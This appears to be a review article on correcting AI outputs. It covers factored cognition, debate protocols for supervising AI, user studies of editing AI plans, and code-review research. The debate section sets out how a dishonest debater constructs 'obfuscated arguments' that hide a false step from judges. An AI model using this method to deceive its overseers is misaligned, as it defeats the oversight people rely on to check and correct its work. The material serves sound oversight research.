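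One question was how well the patients in each group of a medical trial had kept to their treatment. Elicit answered it correctly in 53 percent of cases. In most of the errors, it reported that the paper did not mention the matter when it did. In all 51 of these, the paragraph chosen by the selection step did not contain the answer, so the language model had responded correctly to the text it was given. When the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy rose only to 77 percent, so the writing step also caused errors. Replacing the selection step brought accuracy to 61 percent, and adding worked examples to the writing step brought it to 70 percent.

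| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did patients keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about papers on language technology | 38% | 69% | 100 |

These gains did not always require an elaborate division of the task. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94 percent on the first question, but only 10 percent on the second. For the first question, the researchers had also built a branch that copied their own reasoning. It identified each group of patients and checked whether that group had received a placebo. The record of intermediate results showed that this branch contributed almost nothing, and that nearly all of the improvement came from asking the question separately for each paragraph.

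The repairs also did not always combine well. In one task, the procedure had to list the experiments in a paper, and with the new selection step it was right 55 percent of the time. Adding a step that discarded superfluous paragraphs raised this to 60 percent. Giving the selection step worked examples instead raised it to 65 percent, but making both changes left it at 55 percent. With 50 test cases, some of this may be chance, but we would expect such interactions when one step's output is the next step's input. Each repair changed only one module's code, and the output was still a list of paragraphs, but a later step could be sensitive to which paragraphs were on the list.

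Reppert and colleagues were repairing a procedure rather than a report, so one repair improved every later answer. They also had an answer key for identifying wrong outputs. The manager has neither advantage. Reppert and colleagues showed that people can trace failures to single steps and fix them there, but not how much effort this takes, because they did not record how long each diagnosis took.

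The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its language model, text-davinci-002, could read only a few thousand words at a time, so choosing the right paragraph was crucial, but current models can read an ordinary paper whole. Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually diagnose and repair such procedures themselves, and Plan-and-Patch, the 2026 method for repairing agents' plans, is a step in that direction. Reppert and colleagues also feared that without better tools, training on final answers would overtake process supervision, in which people or models give feedback on each step. Training on final results has since become standard.

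### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano came across arguments in which, unlike in the trials so far, a competent person could not see the fault however long they looked at the faulty step. They were testing debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend different answers to a question. One divides an answer into smaller claims, the other chooses a claim to attack, and they continue until they disagree about something small enough for a judge to check.

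When debate works, it finds faults very efficiently. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one model submits a large pull request and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one line that relies on a library, and then to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge looks up the version and doesn't have to read the rest of the pull request.

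Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in this way. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They called these "obfuscated arguments" and described a general method for making them.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and whose truth neither side can easily work out. She then makes two claims:

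1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim fails, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim fails. Her opponent knows that one claim is wrong but can't tell which. She then splits each claim in a similar way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks a hundred at random has about a one in ten chance of finding it.

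Such arguments are hard to recognise by their length and complexity, because honest arguments about difficult questions can be similarly long and complex. Barnes and Christiano wrote honest arguments for two of their physics problems. Each contained about 20 to 30 claims, with much of the tree still unwritten, and an error in any one of many claims could have overturned the conclusion. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single small claim. The film judges, who disagreed widely about much simpler steps, could not have been that certain.

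Experts rarely reach their conclusions through the steps they would have to explain to a layperson. They use concepts and intuitions from experience, and replacing these with steps anyone can check makes the argument far longer. The same may hold for AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for the AI to write out, even if the version the AI itself can judge is short.

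Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. They would if the argument is small enough to check thoroughly, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. In the discussion of their report, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. A twenty-page sales report is short enough, so the manager has little to fear from obfuscation. The danger is greater with work that nobody will read in full, such as a very large program, where an accidental error can be as hard to find as a deliberate one.

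### Winning a debate without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed new rules under which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its answer into claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability of each claim. The prover then picks one claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim, and in the last round human judgment settles the bet. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the error, and its gain is proportional to the size of the error.

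Suppose the prover presents ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can give each claim a 90 percent probability. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that claim into ten more in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument it doesn't understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average winnings in this way without vastly more computation. They also proved that an honest prover can beat any estimator, as long as it can answer its own smaller questions correctly and its argument is stable.

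An argument is stable if small doubts about its claims produce only a small doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, suppose each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is then at most ρ × ε, however the errors are distributed. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical drug that 40 of 60 studies find effective. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. In the worst case, a random 10 are always wrong, so each of the 40 has a 25 percent chance of being wrong and the majority disappears every time. This makes ρ 100/25, or 4. In a proof that needs all 40 of its steps, the worst case is that one random step is always wrong. Each step then has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, but the proof fails every time, so ρ is 40.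 The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug studies and 64,000 for the proof.

Under these rules, an unstable argument loses even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, and suggest that models could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But plans and programs often resemble the proof more than the drug studies, because a single error can spoil them, as the wrong exchange rate spoiled the sales report. A programmer can make the case for a piece of code more stable by adding overlapping tests, so that the case does not depend on any single test.

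The new rules also help less with correction than with oversight. An estimator can win by assigning low probabilities without locating the flaw. The judge then has good reason to reject the work but doesn't know what to change, and has to ask for a new version. The rules may still help correction indirectly, because a prover that keeps losing with fragile arguments has an incentive to look for sturdier ones.

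So far this is a mathematical result, and its authors leave open how to build the rules into the training of real models. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so each round can contain only a few. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors later found the error and corrected the definition.

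### Whether dividing a problem is the hard part

Debate and factored cognition both need someone to divide the problem well. Some AI safety researchers object that this is the hardest part, and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows it. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants, but she has to rely on a lawyer who knows the law and not her needs. She would usually end up with a better contract if she were also a lawyer. Firms have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries and still haven't. The researchers also see the programming relay as confirmation, although it was too small and informal to be strong evidence.

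Defenders reply that copies of a model, unlike employees, can all share one goal. Once somebody has worked out a good way for the copies to cooperate, every copy can use it, while a company has to train each new person. The objectors doubt that conflicting goals are the main obstacle. They point to startups of about twenty people who all wanted the same thing and still struggled to coordinate. They also expect that in a very large tree, persuasive answers will tend to move up whether or not they are right, because someone at each level chooses what to pass on.

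Another reply is that the tree of questions could be far larger than any organisation has ever been, so our experience of organisations may be a poor guide to it. If every question leads to two more and this happens a hundred times, the tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. The objectors answer that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that we would need a specific reason to expect this to reverse. Both sides agree that some problems divide well, as production lines show. They disagree about whether nearly all important problems do, which a general method for supervising AI would require. Both rely mostly on analogies, and the experiments with film reviews and puzzles are too small to settle the question.

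The dispute is mostly about whether many workers with little context can solve a problem together. A plan can be easy to correct even if they can't, because a single model can write it with access to all of the context and still present it in separate modules. The person who corrects the plan can then use the model's breakdown of the problem instead of having to work one out. *AGISF Week 4* makes a related point, that dividing tasks remains useful for checking the work of AI systems even if it can't solve every problem.

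Part of the objection still applies. An engineer who had worked on many technical teams recalled that a problem with a laser was sometimes best solved by switching to a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip by realising that the customer needed something else. Someone who saw only the laser module could confirm that it was faulty, but might then spend weeks fixing that module. Choosing the correction that takes the least work sometimes requires knowing more about the other modules than finding the fault did.

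## Experiments with people who edit AI plans

The volunteers in the programming relay had ten minutes to make sense of a stranger's notes before they could add anything. Someone editing an AI system's plan is in a better position, because she can usually see the whole plan and knows what she wants from it. Since 2024, several research groups have tested how much people gain from editing by giving them a language model's plan or analysis and letting them change it in various ways.

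### Six errands and 248 people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Each of the 248 participants used a simulated assistant, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, for the same six tasks, which included setting alarms and booking flights. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Half the participants could edit the plan first by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the rest had to use it unchanged. Half of each group could approve or change every action as the assistant carried out the plan. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

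Three of the six plans were faulty. In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant performs only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants could fix this with a button that splits a step in two.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether each errand ended correctly. In the table, the first score after editing is for people who could edit only the plan, and the second is for people who could also change the actions.

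| Errand | Plan score as written | Plan score after editing | Correct result: no control | Control of actions only | Control of plan only | Control of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
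| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. It made the TV repair plan worse and lowered the scores of all three good plans, by about 0.4 points on average. Part of that drop comes from the scale, since a plan that starts at 5 can only go down. But editing did harm the alarm plan, because significantly fewer people ended up with the right alarms.

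Of the 121 people who could change plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps more often than they added and split them combined. But people often failed to recognise which plans needed editing. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Among those who could not edit, between 79 and 97 percent, depending on the plan, said they trusted a faulty one. People who could edit were no better at judging whether their plan deserved trust. Participants in all four groups were right about half the time, the same score they would have got by trusting all six original plans.

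The faults were hard to see partly because participants reading the plan could not tell what action the assistant would take for each step. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the predicted action next to the step, so that people can see the effect of an edit before committing to it. The trip errand supports this idea. Its plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed each action could compare the itinerary with the request. Most of them still didn't get a correct result, but 22 to 23 percent did, compared with 3 to 6 percent of the others.

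### Dividing up a data analysis

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues had eighteen regular Python programmers each use three versions of a data-analysis assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, with two tasks per version. The conversational version, like ChatGPT, wrote and ran a complete analysis, which the user could correct only by sending another message. The stepwise version worked on one subgoal at a time and let the user edit its assumptions and code before the next subgoal appeared. The phasewise version first listed its assumptions about every relevant column of data, then its plan, then the code, and let the user edit each.

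Every task contained two traps. In one task, which asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, the assistant overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to extract the numbers from the ratings column. The researchers ran each task ten times on each version beforehand to make sure the assistant always failed without help.

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two divided versions, and found it easier to intervene and to check the results. But across the 108 task episodes, they said 31 times that they had finished when a fault remained. This happened 13 times with the conversational version, 10 with the phasewise and 8 with the stepwise. The divided versions did better, but if all three were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance about 60 percent of the time. Average times did not differ significantly either, at about nine minutes for the conversational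 version, ten for the stepwise and eleven for the phasewise.

The divided versions also let people edit the code directly and ask questions about it in a side panel. The conversational version had neither feature, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the sense of control came from dividing the analysis. Participants often complained that they could not edit the conversational version's code. One of them copied a line into a message, changed it there, and asked the assistant to put it back.

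### Why people avoided some edits

When a participant edited an early step in the divided versions, the system regenerated everything after it, so any earlier edits to those later steps disappeared from the current version, although the old version remained in a separate tab. One participant discovered this only after losing an edit. Another wanted to change something at the beginning of the analysis but held back because "everything underneath it will drop". A third didn't want to reread everything after each small change.

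In the sales example, suppose the manager rewords the summary in step 9 and then corrects the exchange rate in step 3. A system like this would regenerate steps 4 to 10, because it would treat a plan with several branches as a single chain. Correcting the rate would take her a minute, but she would lose her new wording and have to reread the customer counts in step 6 and the late deliveries in step 8, although neither depends on the rate.

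So people had a good reason to leave an early fault alone, or to patch its effects further down. But patching makes the later steps contradict the earlier ones. Some participants accepted this, and one said that by then they had "taken over from the AI". The participant who feared that everything would drop proposed a better solution, in which the system keeps the later parts that an edit has made invalid and highlights them. To do that, the system has to track which parts depend on which.

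### Four ways to change a plan graph

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws a plan as a graph. Each box is a task for one of four AI agents, and each arrow shows a result that one task passes to another. The table lists the four ways a user can change the graph, with the average ease-of-use rating for each and the number of the study's 13 participants who liked it best.

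| Way of editing | What the user does | What the model may rewrite | Ease of use (out of 7) | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | Changes boxes and arrows by hand | Nothing | 5.2 | 0 |
| Assisted merging and splitting | Selects boxes and presses a button | The selected boxes | 6.0 | 5 |
| Targeted feedback | Selects boxes and describes a change | The selected boxes | 5.8 | 4 |
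| Global feedback | Describes a change | The whole plan | 5.8 | 4 |

Targeted feedback treats the selected boxes as a module. The model receives only those boxes and their interface, and it must keep the interface unchanged so that the new part fits back into the plan.

The participants, who all worked at one industrial research laboratory, received plans that could contain errors and had to correctly answer questions such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. Each person answered four questions with the full system and four with a basic version that offered only simple manual edits and global feedback. He, Kim and colleagues expected better plans from the full system, but the plans scored 2.8 out of 3 with it and 2.9 with the basic version. Participants got 33 of 52 answers right with the full system and 37 of 52 with the basic one. The difference of four answers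 may well be chance, but the results show no sign of the expected improvement.

Participants rated changing the graph as less mentally demanding with the full system (3.9 out of 7) than with the basic version (4.4), even though they performed more operations with it (45 on average, compared with 30). They took just over eight minutes per question with either system.

When choosing how to edit, participants weighed effort against control and risk. Manual editing was laborious, but they knew exactly what would change. Global feedback took only one sentence to write, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would wreck the plan. Manual editing therefore has a high E and a low R, and the reverse is true of global feedback. Most people combined the methods by using feedback for a large change, repairing the details by hand, and running the plan again. This explains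 why they kept using manual editing although nobody called it their favourite.

Users have to work out where the faulty part of a plan begins and ends before they can select it for targeted feedback. Participants who used assisted merging and splitting tended to finish with better plans than those who used targeted feedback. But participants chose their own method, so they may have turned to targeted feedback when a plan was harder to fix.

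The researchers also noticed that participants checked less as the session went on, though they did not count the checks. Early on, participants recalculated numbers by hand and opened intermediate results. Later, they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and He, Kim and colleagues attribute the change to fatigue. Participants rated their trust in information from language models in general at 3.6 out of 7, and their trust in AMBIPOM's merging and splitting tools at 5.5. The researchers treat this as a rise in trust and call it a paradox that checking declined at the same time, but the two ratings measure trust in different things, so they don't show that anyone's trust grew.

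### Correcting a plan while the agent carries it out

In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, participants could not return to the plan once the assistant had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It puts an agent's plan inside the document where a researcher keeps project notes. The researcher can edit steps, assign some to herself, run one step or all of them, correct a step's result, and change the rest of the plan in response.

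Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one open question from their own projects and a chat interface with the same underlying agent for another. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ease of use did not differ significantly, and the median rating for usefulness was 3.5 for both. Because these were real research questions, nobody could mark the answers as right or wrong, so the study can't show whether better steering produced better research.

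How people spent their time changed more clearly. Participants spent 54 percent of the chat session just reading the agent's output, but 34 percent of the Cocoa session, where they spent more time correcting the output. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed.

Several participants ran plans one step at a time to avoid the regeneration that had bothered the data analysts. One explained that changing the first result after running everything would make the system run all the later steps again. By correcting each result before anything depended on it, they reduced the work of carrying the change through (P) to almost nothing. This requires the person to be present at every step. Two participants preferred to let the agent run ahead while they read, and to go back only if something was wrong.

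Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. They assigned more of the steps to themselves than they had in the laboratory, particularly writing and strategic decisions. They also kept good early results and reworked only what came after. One participant saw no need to repeat a literature search that had already found the right papers. Microsoft's Magentic-UI also lets users add, edit and remove the steps of an agent's plan, as He, Kim and colleagues note.

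*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studies corrections made after an agent has failed. Its tool, AGDebugger, records the messages that a team of five agents exchange. A user can go back to any message, rewrite it, and run the team again from there. One test question was how many times a baseball player had batted in 1977. The agents exchanged 71 messages, about 6,400 words in total, and gave a wrong answer.

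Six people first looked for the errors in 15-minute sessions, and on average they read for about 10 minutes before changing any message. Eight others then received a list of those errors and had half an hour to guide the agents to the right answer. They rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, but only two of them succeeded.

The participants who failed often couldn't tell whether an edit had made any difference. The agents might ignore a rewritten message and follow the earlier ones, or behave differently by chance. One frustrated participant wrote an instruction in capital letters. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning, where the agents had less earlier text to follow. Some failed edits asked for something the agents could not do, such as giving the web-browsing agent three websites to visit when it could do only one task at a time.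 Going back to an earlier message also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, however the interface is designed.

### Editing a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers have begun to let people edit that text too. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which turns the reasoning into a hierarchy of topics so that users can add or remove considerations. The paper reports that its 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the model towards answers that suited them.

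People who correct such reasoning rarely correct all of it. *Deep Interaction* (2026) reports that a flawed chain of reasoning usually starts correctly, goes wrong in the middle, and then follows a sensible strategy but carries over the earlier errors. Users mostly edit the middle, and to save effort they may delete the later steps, revise some of them, or leave them unchanged. Deleting these steps discards a good strategy, but the model may reuse the wrong numbers if they are left in place. The paper's method therefore marks the user's change for the model and hides numbers, so that the model follows the old strategy without copying the old results. For the sales report, it would keep the instruction to add up revenue by month but blank out the totals.

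The simpler solution is to regenerate every step after the correction and have the user judge the new response. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this procedure to compare reasoning written for readers with ordinary model reasoning. Regeneration avoids leftover numbers, but users have to reread steps they may already have approved. Both methods also assume that the model's answer depends on the reasoning it displays. If it doesn't, a person can correct every line and still get the same wrong answer.

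### Plan review in products

Commercial assistants offer less direct control than these prototypes. According to He, Kim and colleagues, users of GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research, Google's tool for writing research reports, read the plan in a chat and ask for changes in a message. Feng and colleagues add that Google's tool can regenerate its plan in response.

Regenerating the whole plan is less of a burden at this stage, because the user can reread a ten-line plan in about a minute. Being able to edit the lines directly may not matter much for a plan that short. The bigger risk is that she misses a fault and approves the plan.

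Neither study reports how often users of these products change a plan before they accept it. In the laboratory, 86 percent of the people who could edit the errand plans changed at least one, and Cocoa's users edited a third of their steps. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because participants had just completed a tutorial on editing and, in the errand study, earned a five-pence bonus for every good plan.

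### Why people gain control but not accuracy

Kazemitabaar and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both compared editable plans with a chat. People in both studies felt better able to direct the system when they could edit the plan, but neither study found better results. AGDebugger's users were enthusiastic about it, although it helped only two of them reach the right answer. The greater sense of control seems to come from being able to edit at all. AMBIPOM's extra tools did not make changes match participants' intentions any better than a version that already allowed direct editing. However, people who edited the errand plans became less confident in them.

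Some of the enthusiasm may be politeness, because participants in most of these studies could probably guess which version the researchers had built and hoped would win. Politeness affects ratings more easily than it affects the number of faults people miss, but it doesn't explain why the results failed to improve.

Poor detection explains much of the failure to correct errors. Most people trusted the faulty errand plans, and the data analysts often stopped too early. When the experimenter told the analysts what they had missed, they could usually repair it, and they completed 101 of the 108 task episodes. This agrees with the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, where easier repair helps only with errors that the worker has already found. But detection doesn't explain everything, because six of AGDebugger's eight users failed even with a list of the errors. They lacked a reliable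 way to turn a correction into different behaviour. The effect of editing an instruction depends on how the model interprets it, so it is harder to predict than the effect of editing code or an exchange rate.

People miss faults even when they are fresh, though fatigue probably makes detection worse in long sessions. In the group that could review actions but not edit plans, only about two of 64 people distrusted the faulty plan for the TV repair. The errands came in random order, so about ten of the 64 must have seen this plan first, and nearly all of them trusted it.

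Weak models also limited what editing could achieve. GPT-3.5-turbo got the wrong result from about a third of the plans with a perfect score, so even a good edit might still fail to produce the right result. But plans that scored 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for plans that scored 1 or 2. It would therefore have been well worth the effort to repair the currency plan, which most people did not do.

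As newer models make fewer mistakes, it matters more that people can tell which plans to leave alone. He, Kim and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced only 5. If people edited 40 of GPT-5-mini's plans, one of them faulty, with the same effects as in the errand study, they would gain about 0.4 points on the faulty plan and lose about 0.4 on each of the other 39. People give newer models harder tasks, so the share of faulty plans in practice may be larger.

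Some of these studies may have missed real benefits because their samples were small. If dividing an analysis reduced missed faults from 13 to 8, that would be valuable, but an experiment with 18 people could easily fail to confirm it. The errand study was large enough to find a moderate effect, and it found that editing helped with one plan and harmed others. A larger sample would measure that mixed result more precisely but would not make it positive.

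These findings suggest that designers should put more work into helping people find faults and foresee the effects of an edit. He, Kim and colleagues propose that systems preview each change and warn about missing inputs before applying it. In the data-analysis study, one task asked for popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the assistant counted "Unknown" as a genre. The phasewise version showed a summary of the values in each column next to the assistant's assumptions about that column. One participant saw "Unknown" in the summary and immediately corrected the assumption.

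## Studies of code review: whether small, separate changes help reviewers

People who edited AI plans often failed because they did not notice the faults. Programmers have long looked for faults in one another's work by reviewing patches before merging them. Review tools record this work, so researchers can study millions of real reviews as well as run experiments.

### Tangled changes and small patches

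Suppose a programmer corrects the exchange rate in a program that produces the yearly sales report. While he has the file open, he also renames some functions and redesigns the chart. If he submits all of this as one patch, it is a tangled change, one that combines edits with unrelated purposes. The reviewer has to work out which lines belong to the correction. If the new chart is unreadable, undoing the patch will also bring back the wrong rate.

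In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller found that up to 15 percent of the bug fixes in five open-source projects were tangled, meaning that they combined unrelated changes. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) inspected 453 changes from four projects and found that 17 percent dealt with more than one issue. The share was 8 percent in one project and 29 percent in another.

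A tangled change can be very small. One change that Tao and Kim examined altered only six lines of a charting library, but it combined a bug fix, the removal of an unnecessary keyword, and some reformatting. A large change can also have a single purpose, such as renaming one function in 300 places.

Advice to programmers usually covers both the size and the purpose of a code change. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) gives examples. Google considers 100 lines reasonable and 1,000 too many. The Linux project asks for a separate patch for each logical change, and limits patches for its stable releases to 100 lines. The guidance for Phabricator, a review tool that Facebook used, is to make each change "as small as possible, but no smaller", which leaves the size to the programmer.

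### Two defects in an arcade game, and a third that almost nobody found

The most direct test of this advice is an experiment by di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. The 28 participants (12 professional developers and 16 graduate students) each added three small features to a simple arcade game of about 3,000 lines to get to know the code. They then reviewed two changes, totalling about 100 lines in seven files, in which the researchers had planted three defects. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved some code that all the enemies shared into one place.

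Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if separating the changes had no effect.

| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Defects wrongly reported | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
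| Improvements suggested | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Separating the changes therefore did not help reviewers find defects or finish sooner. Both groups correctly answered the four questions about the purpose of the changes, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference in understanding.

The result for wrongly reported defects is weaker than it looks. The published standard deviations imply that nobody made more than one wrong report, so 6 of the 14 people in one group made a wrong report, compared with 1 of 14 in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers also tested six outcomes, not counting the questionnaire, and did not adjust for multiple tests because they considered such adjustments harmful. If there were no real effects, six independent tests would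 have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Screen recordings suggest why the effect might still be real. Reviewers given separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. One reviewer of the combined version wrongly objected that only one class used a certain method, a mistake they could have caught by checking the other classes. Di Biase and colleagues think this extra reading also explains why separation saved no time. Reviewers with two pull requests had to close the first and reorient themselves in the second.

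The experiment may have made the tangled change easier to review than it would be in practice, because a hundred lines with two purposes is manageable for someone who has just spent time with the code and has nothing else to review that day. The experiment was also so small that, by a rough calculation from the published averages, its data are compatible with separation either raising the number of defects found by a quarter or cutting it by half.

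### Tools that split a patch

Separating changes takes effort, so researchers have built tools that do it automatically. Tao and Kim's tool links two changed lines if one depends on the other, if both only change formatting, or if they change in a similar way. Each group of linked lines becomes a slice that the reviewer can read separately. For 54 of 78 tangled changes, the slices exactly matched a division that three people had agreed on. The tool could fail on simple cases. When a programmer removed an unnecessary "(long)" from one statement and an unnecessary "(int)" from another, the tool put these edits in different slices because the deleted text differed.

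Eighteen students then answered questions about twelve tangled changes, half of them shown in slices and half arranged by file as usual. Their average score was 9.4 with slices and 7.9 without. They took longer with slices, 41 minutes compared with 36, perhaps because the display was unfamiliar.

One possible reason Tao and Kim found a benefit and di Biase and colleagues did not is that each of Tao and Kim's students worked under both conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. Another is that their questions were more demanding and often told the student what to look for, such as an edit that did not fit the pattern of the others. In one change, a programmer had renamed a variable in one line but not in the next, a real bug that the tests had not caught. The tool put these lines in their own slice, where the mismatch was easier to see. However, Tao and Kim used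 only changes that the tool had divided well, and badly divided slices might be worse for a reader than no slices.

*Helping Developers Help Themselves* (Barnett et al., 2015), a study at Microsoft, applied a similar tool to 1,000 changes to Office. The tool divided 42 percent of them into two or more substantial parts. This figure probably overstates how many were tangled, because the tool could separate edits with one purpose, such as adding the same log message to many methods. Sixteen of 20 developers agreed with how the tool had divided their own changes, which is evidence that the divisions were sensible. But these developers already knew what their changes were for, so their agreement doesn't show that the divisions would help someone unfamiliar with the changes review them.

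### Small changes in large projects

Google requires a review of every change to its main code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million of these changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours, compared with 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Chrome OS and Microsoft. Developers waited less than an hour for the first comments on a small change and about five hours on a very large one.

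Google's small changes may contribute to this speed, but the company also expects quick replies and usually needs only one person's approval. Kudrjavets and colleagues expected smaller pull requests to merge sooner, and tested this on 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects in ten programming languages. The rank correlation between size and time to merge was only 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that a larger pull request always takes longer. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across languages, and from 0.13 to 0.30 in eight projects that used other review tools.

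Kudrjavets and colleagues report a positive correlation between patch size and time to merge in every language and project they list, so their conclusion that the two are unrelated is a little too strong. But the correlation is weak enough that a programmer who halves a patch should not expect it to be merged noticeably sooner. Their data also exclude unmerged pull requests, so they can't show whether large patches are more likely to be abandoned.

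The size of a change has little effect on how soon it is merged, probably because most of the time before a merge is spent waiting. At Google, the median developer reviewed four changes a week and the median time spent reviewing was 2.6 hours a week, which suggests roughly 40 minutes per change. In the 100 open-source projects, the median pull request took about 17 hours to merge, so halving a 40-minute review would hardly shorten that. When a programmer splits a patch and the second half depends on the first, they also have to wait until the first half is merged before submitting the second.

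A reviewer can miss a defect even in a short patch if she does not know what the code should do. In di Biase and colleagues' study, only one of the 28 participants found the third planted defect. Separating changes may even hide a fault caused by two changes interacting, because no reviewer sees them side by side.

Programmers may still have good reasons to prefer separate changes. Participants in the arcade game experiment rated the separate pull requests as better structured, and some who received the combined version asked for it to be split in two. Separate changes also help after the review, when someone wants to undo one and keep the other. They reduce the effort of changing the faulty part (E) and of carrying the change through (P), which neither experiment measured. Reviewers also have aims other than catching bugs. One of Google's first employees said that the company introduced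 code review mainly to make people write code that others could understand. In a survey of 44 Google engineers about a recent change, only two said that the reviewers had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review valuable.

### Pull requests written by agents

Coding agents have made the question more urgent because they can produce patches much faster than people can read them. AIDev, a dataset many researchers use to study such patches, contains 932,791 pull requests that agents made in 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

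*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The Claude Code pull requests date from its first two months, in early 2025.

| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
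| More than one purpose, in a sample of those merged | 39.9% | 12.2% |

When a pull request needed revision, the amount of work did not differ significantly between the two groups. Nearly half of the agent's revised pull requests needed bug fixes. Size was among the reasons for rejecting some of the others.

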